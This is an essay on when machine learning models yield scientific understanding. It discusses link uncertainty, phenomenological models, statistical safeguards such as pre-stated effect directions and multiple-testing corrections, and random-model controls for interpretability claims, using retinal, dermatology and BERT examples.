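Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that when scientists can't use a model to understand something, the reason is usually that they lack evidence connecting the model to the world, and rarely that the model is opaque. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of actor live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. Eventually the grid becomes segregated. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but only studies of real cities could show whether they do. Learning how a computer runs the simulation wouldn't help answer that, since Schelling ran the model by hand, with coins on a checkerboard.

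Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One recognises melanoma in photographs of the skin. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests didn't set these patients apart. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

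The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Sullivan concludes that although the model predicts well, its link to the causes of sexual orientation is extremely uncertain.

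Her argument works best when experts can see the relevant features. Dermatologists can compare what they see in a mole with what they know. But nobody could collect evidence about the retinal signs of sex until someone had suggested what to measure, so researchers sometimes need to get at least a guess from the model. The guess can be crude, and researchers may be able to test it without the model. For example, L'Imperio and colleagues tested TAF in Italian patients without running the survival network on their slides.

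Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan's comparison with Schelling is misleading because a trained network, unlike a grid of coins, is based on real-world data. Jensen argues that scientists mainly lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns a network finds. She therefore treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it, much as a tide table lists the times of high water but not the Moon's role in causing it.

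That describes widespread TAF well, since it is associated with a higher death rate and nobody has established why. It describes less well the pale eyelid margins that StylEx found, because no one has yet checked whether they are associated with high blood sugar in patients. A model trained on real data can also learn a signal that is linked to the wrong thing. Some of the tissue models that Howard and colleagues tested had learned to recognise hospitals.

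### When a model's predictions describe patients

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask when researchers can learn about the world by analysing a model. They distinguish this from auditing a model to find its faults. An auditor may want to know how a classifier responds to a photograph with impossibly wide vessels, but this is of little use to a scientist studying smokers, because no smoker has vessels that wide.

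In their example, a simple formula predicts the maths grades of pupils in Portugal from their grades in Portuguese. It predicts 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese and adds 0.77 for each point above that average. Both numbers describe the pupils. The individual parameters of a neural network don't, although a network that used all the recorded information about the pupils predicted better (a mean squared error of 8.9 instead of 16.0).

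Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network as a whole can still represent something real. An ideal predictor, m, gives the average outcome for people with a given set of inputs. For a feature F that researchers can measure in the photograph X, the average outcome Y among people with that feature is then

E[Y | F] = E[m(X) | F]

The right-hand side is the average of the ideal predictions over real photographs with that feature. For example, if an ideal smoking classifier gives a probability of 0.2 to half of the photographs with vessels about 160 micrometres wide and 0.4 to the other half, then 30% of the people in those photographs smoke. Widening the vessels in other people's photographs wouldn't give this number, because that measures how the classifier's output changes when a photograph is edited.

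A real classifier only approximates the ideal one, and researchers have a limited number of photographs to average over. Freiesleben and colleagues show how to calculate a margin of error that covers both problems, but the margin is valid only if the learning method is right on average, which nobody can test. In their example, the margin was wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, which few pupils received. Their method also reveals only associations, unless researchers add assumptions about causes.

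Researchers can often study a named sign more simply, without a classifier. For example, a researcher who has measured vessel width in 1,000 people and knows which of them smoke can compare smokers with nonsmokers directly. The averaging is more useful when many photographs lack a recorded outcome. Otherwise, the model is mainly useful as a source of ideas about what to measure.

### Can one feature stand for a whole model?

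Duede disagrees with Ghassemi and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Duede accepts that opacity matters when a model's output is itself the claim, and gives medical diagnosis as an example. Ghassemi and colleagues criticise explanations of decisions about individual patients, which differ from hypotheses about thousands of patients. The harder disagreement is over whether a short description can represent a complicated model.

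Any short description of a classifier leaves out some of what affects its scores, and what is left out can determine the score for a single patient. For example, a feature named in the description might add 0.1 to the score on average, while everything else in the image moves the score up or down by as much as 0.3. Over 1,000 patients, the feature's effect is easy to detect. But one patient with the feature may have a high score mainly because of something else, so "the score is high because of this feature" would be a poor explanation for that patient.

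A doctor can avoid this difficulty by not explaining the score. A pathologist who sees widespread TAF can say that earlier patients with this feature died sooner. That statement depends on the evidence from those patients and would be true without the network. It also gives the doctor a feature to check on the slide, which a score alone doesn't.

### From a story to a claim

Researchers could turn the story about pale eyelid margins into a scientific claim, but they would first have to define paleness without the classifier. StylEx used the classifier while learning to generate images, so if "paleness" simply meant the coordinate that StylEx adjusted, a link with blood sugar might only confirm that the classifier works. Measuring the colour of the margin beside a colour card would give a definition that doesn't depend on the classifier.

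A signal that nobody can put into words, such as whatever Pierson's network found in painful knees, could still be defined by a measurement. Obermeyer's team could calculate the new sign in the ECG even though people described it differently. If nobody can describe or measure a signal, the model's prediction may still be useful, but there is no explanation to test yet.

Researchers should also state the direction of the effect, which a counterfactual image usually suggests, before they look at new patients. If they would accept either paler or redder margins as a success, a feature with no real connection has two chances to pass, and a one-sided 5% threshold applied in each direction lets through 10% of such features. Some signs don't have a single direction. For example, very narrow and very wide vessels could both be unhealthy, in which case researchers can state the expected shape of the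 relationship in advance.

They also need to name a result that would make them give up the idea. "Eyelids reflect blood sugar" is too vague to fail. "The margins of people with high HbA1c are paler by at least 0.3 standard deviations" can fail, but only in a large enough study. With n people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error for such a difference is roughly

1.96 × √(2 / n)

With 50 people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.39 standard deviations, so a measured difference of zero wouldn't rule out a true difference of 0.3. With 200 in each group, the margin is about 0.20, and the same result would count clearly against the claim.

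Someone defending an explanation can still blame a failed prediction on the lighting or the camera. To check this, researchers can measure a known sign in the same photographs, such as the less prominent vessels on the white of the eye in people with low hemoglobin. If the known sign is also missing, the photographs may be at fault. If it is there, the lighting or the camera is a much less plausible reason for the failure.

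The test also needs held-out data, which is hard to spare when a disease is rare. A team with 80 patients may not want to set half of them aside. Cross-validation lets software use every patient for both training and testing because a program can be retrained from scratch each time, but a person who has looked at all 80 photographs can't forget them. The team could form its ideas on a small share of the photographs, as Delavari and colleagues did, or ask another hospital to run the test.

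Finally, researchers have to count every hypothesis they tested. StylEx produced 42 attributes that passed its filter. If a team tested 42 independent features that had nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that at least one would pass at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴², or 88%. Nobody can list every idea and every way of measuring colour they considered during months of looking at pictures. But if the team publishes a short list of hypotheses and measurements before opening new data, they only have to count the tests on that list.

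### The dead salmon

A team could follow all these rules and still overestimate what the model has learned, because people can find a plausible explanation even for a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scan study with a similar lesson. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond.

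The analysis tested each of the thousands of small cubes in a brain scan separately, without correcting for the number of tests. Such a correction removes this kind of error, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that some errors in explaining AI are harder to remove because they come from making the wrong comparison.

The paper demonstrates this with BERT, a language model. The team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's internal numbers whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random settings. Their success therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to recognise opinions. Even a random network gives different numbers for different words, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words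 like "wonderful".

The fair comparison is therefore with a meaningless model, not with guessing. If researchers apply the same procedure to B meaningless models, the P-value is

p = (1 + number of meaningless models that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 meaningless models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of the 20 does as well as the real model, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

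This control can also produce a positive result. Another experiment tested whether a language model's internal numbers predict the map coordinates of places. Before passing through the model's layers, the numbers already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final layers of the trained model clearly outperformed the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

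For retinal photographs, researchers could compare a classifier trained on the correct sex labels with 20 trained on shuffled labels. They would make counterfactual images for each classifier, ask a separate group of people to name what changes, and then measure all the named features in new photographs. If the features named for the correctly trained classifier separated men from women better than those named for any of the other 20, that would be evidence that the classifier contributed to the discovery.

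Twenty-one groups of ophthalmologists would be hard to recruit. An easier version would mix the images from one or two meaningless classifiers into a panel's work without telling the panel. This couldn't produce a small P-value, but it would expose a panel that finds a convincing medical explanation for everything.

The control is also easy to pass, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Changes produced by a shuffled-label classifier may look so odd that no one would mistake them for a sign of disease. A stricter control would use a classifier trained on a real but irrelevant label, such as which of two cameras took the photograph. If the panel names "more prominent vessels" for both sex and camera, the name probably reflects what eye doctors tend to notice.

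A feature that people first noticed in images from a meaningless model could still be real. Men's and women's retinas differ in some ways however people came to notice them, and a good test on new patients would show these differences. Researchers therefore don't need the control for a claim about the population, but they do need it to claim that the model uses the feature or led them to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

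An explanation that beats every meaningless model may not be the only one that fits. A network can have two internal parts that are each enough, like the classifier that accepts a sign in either the optic disc or the vessels. The paper gives an example of a tiny network where the two explanations are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one. Switching on each part separately, when the input would leave both off, shows that each can change the output. Without such a test, researchers should report that either part is enough, instead of choosing the one that makes the better story.
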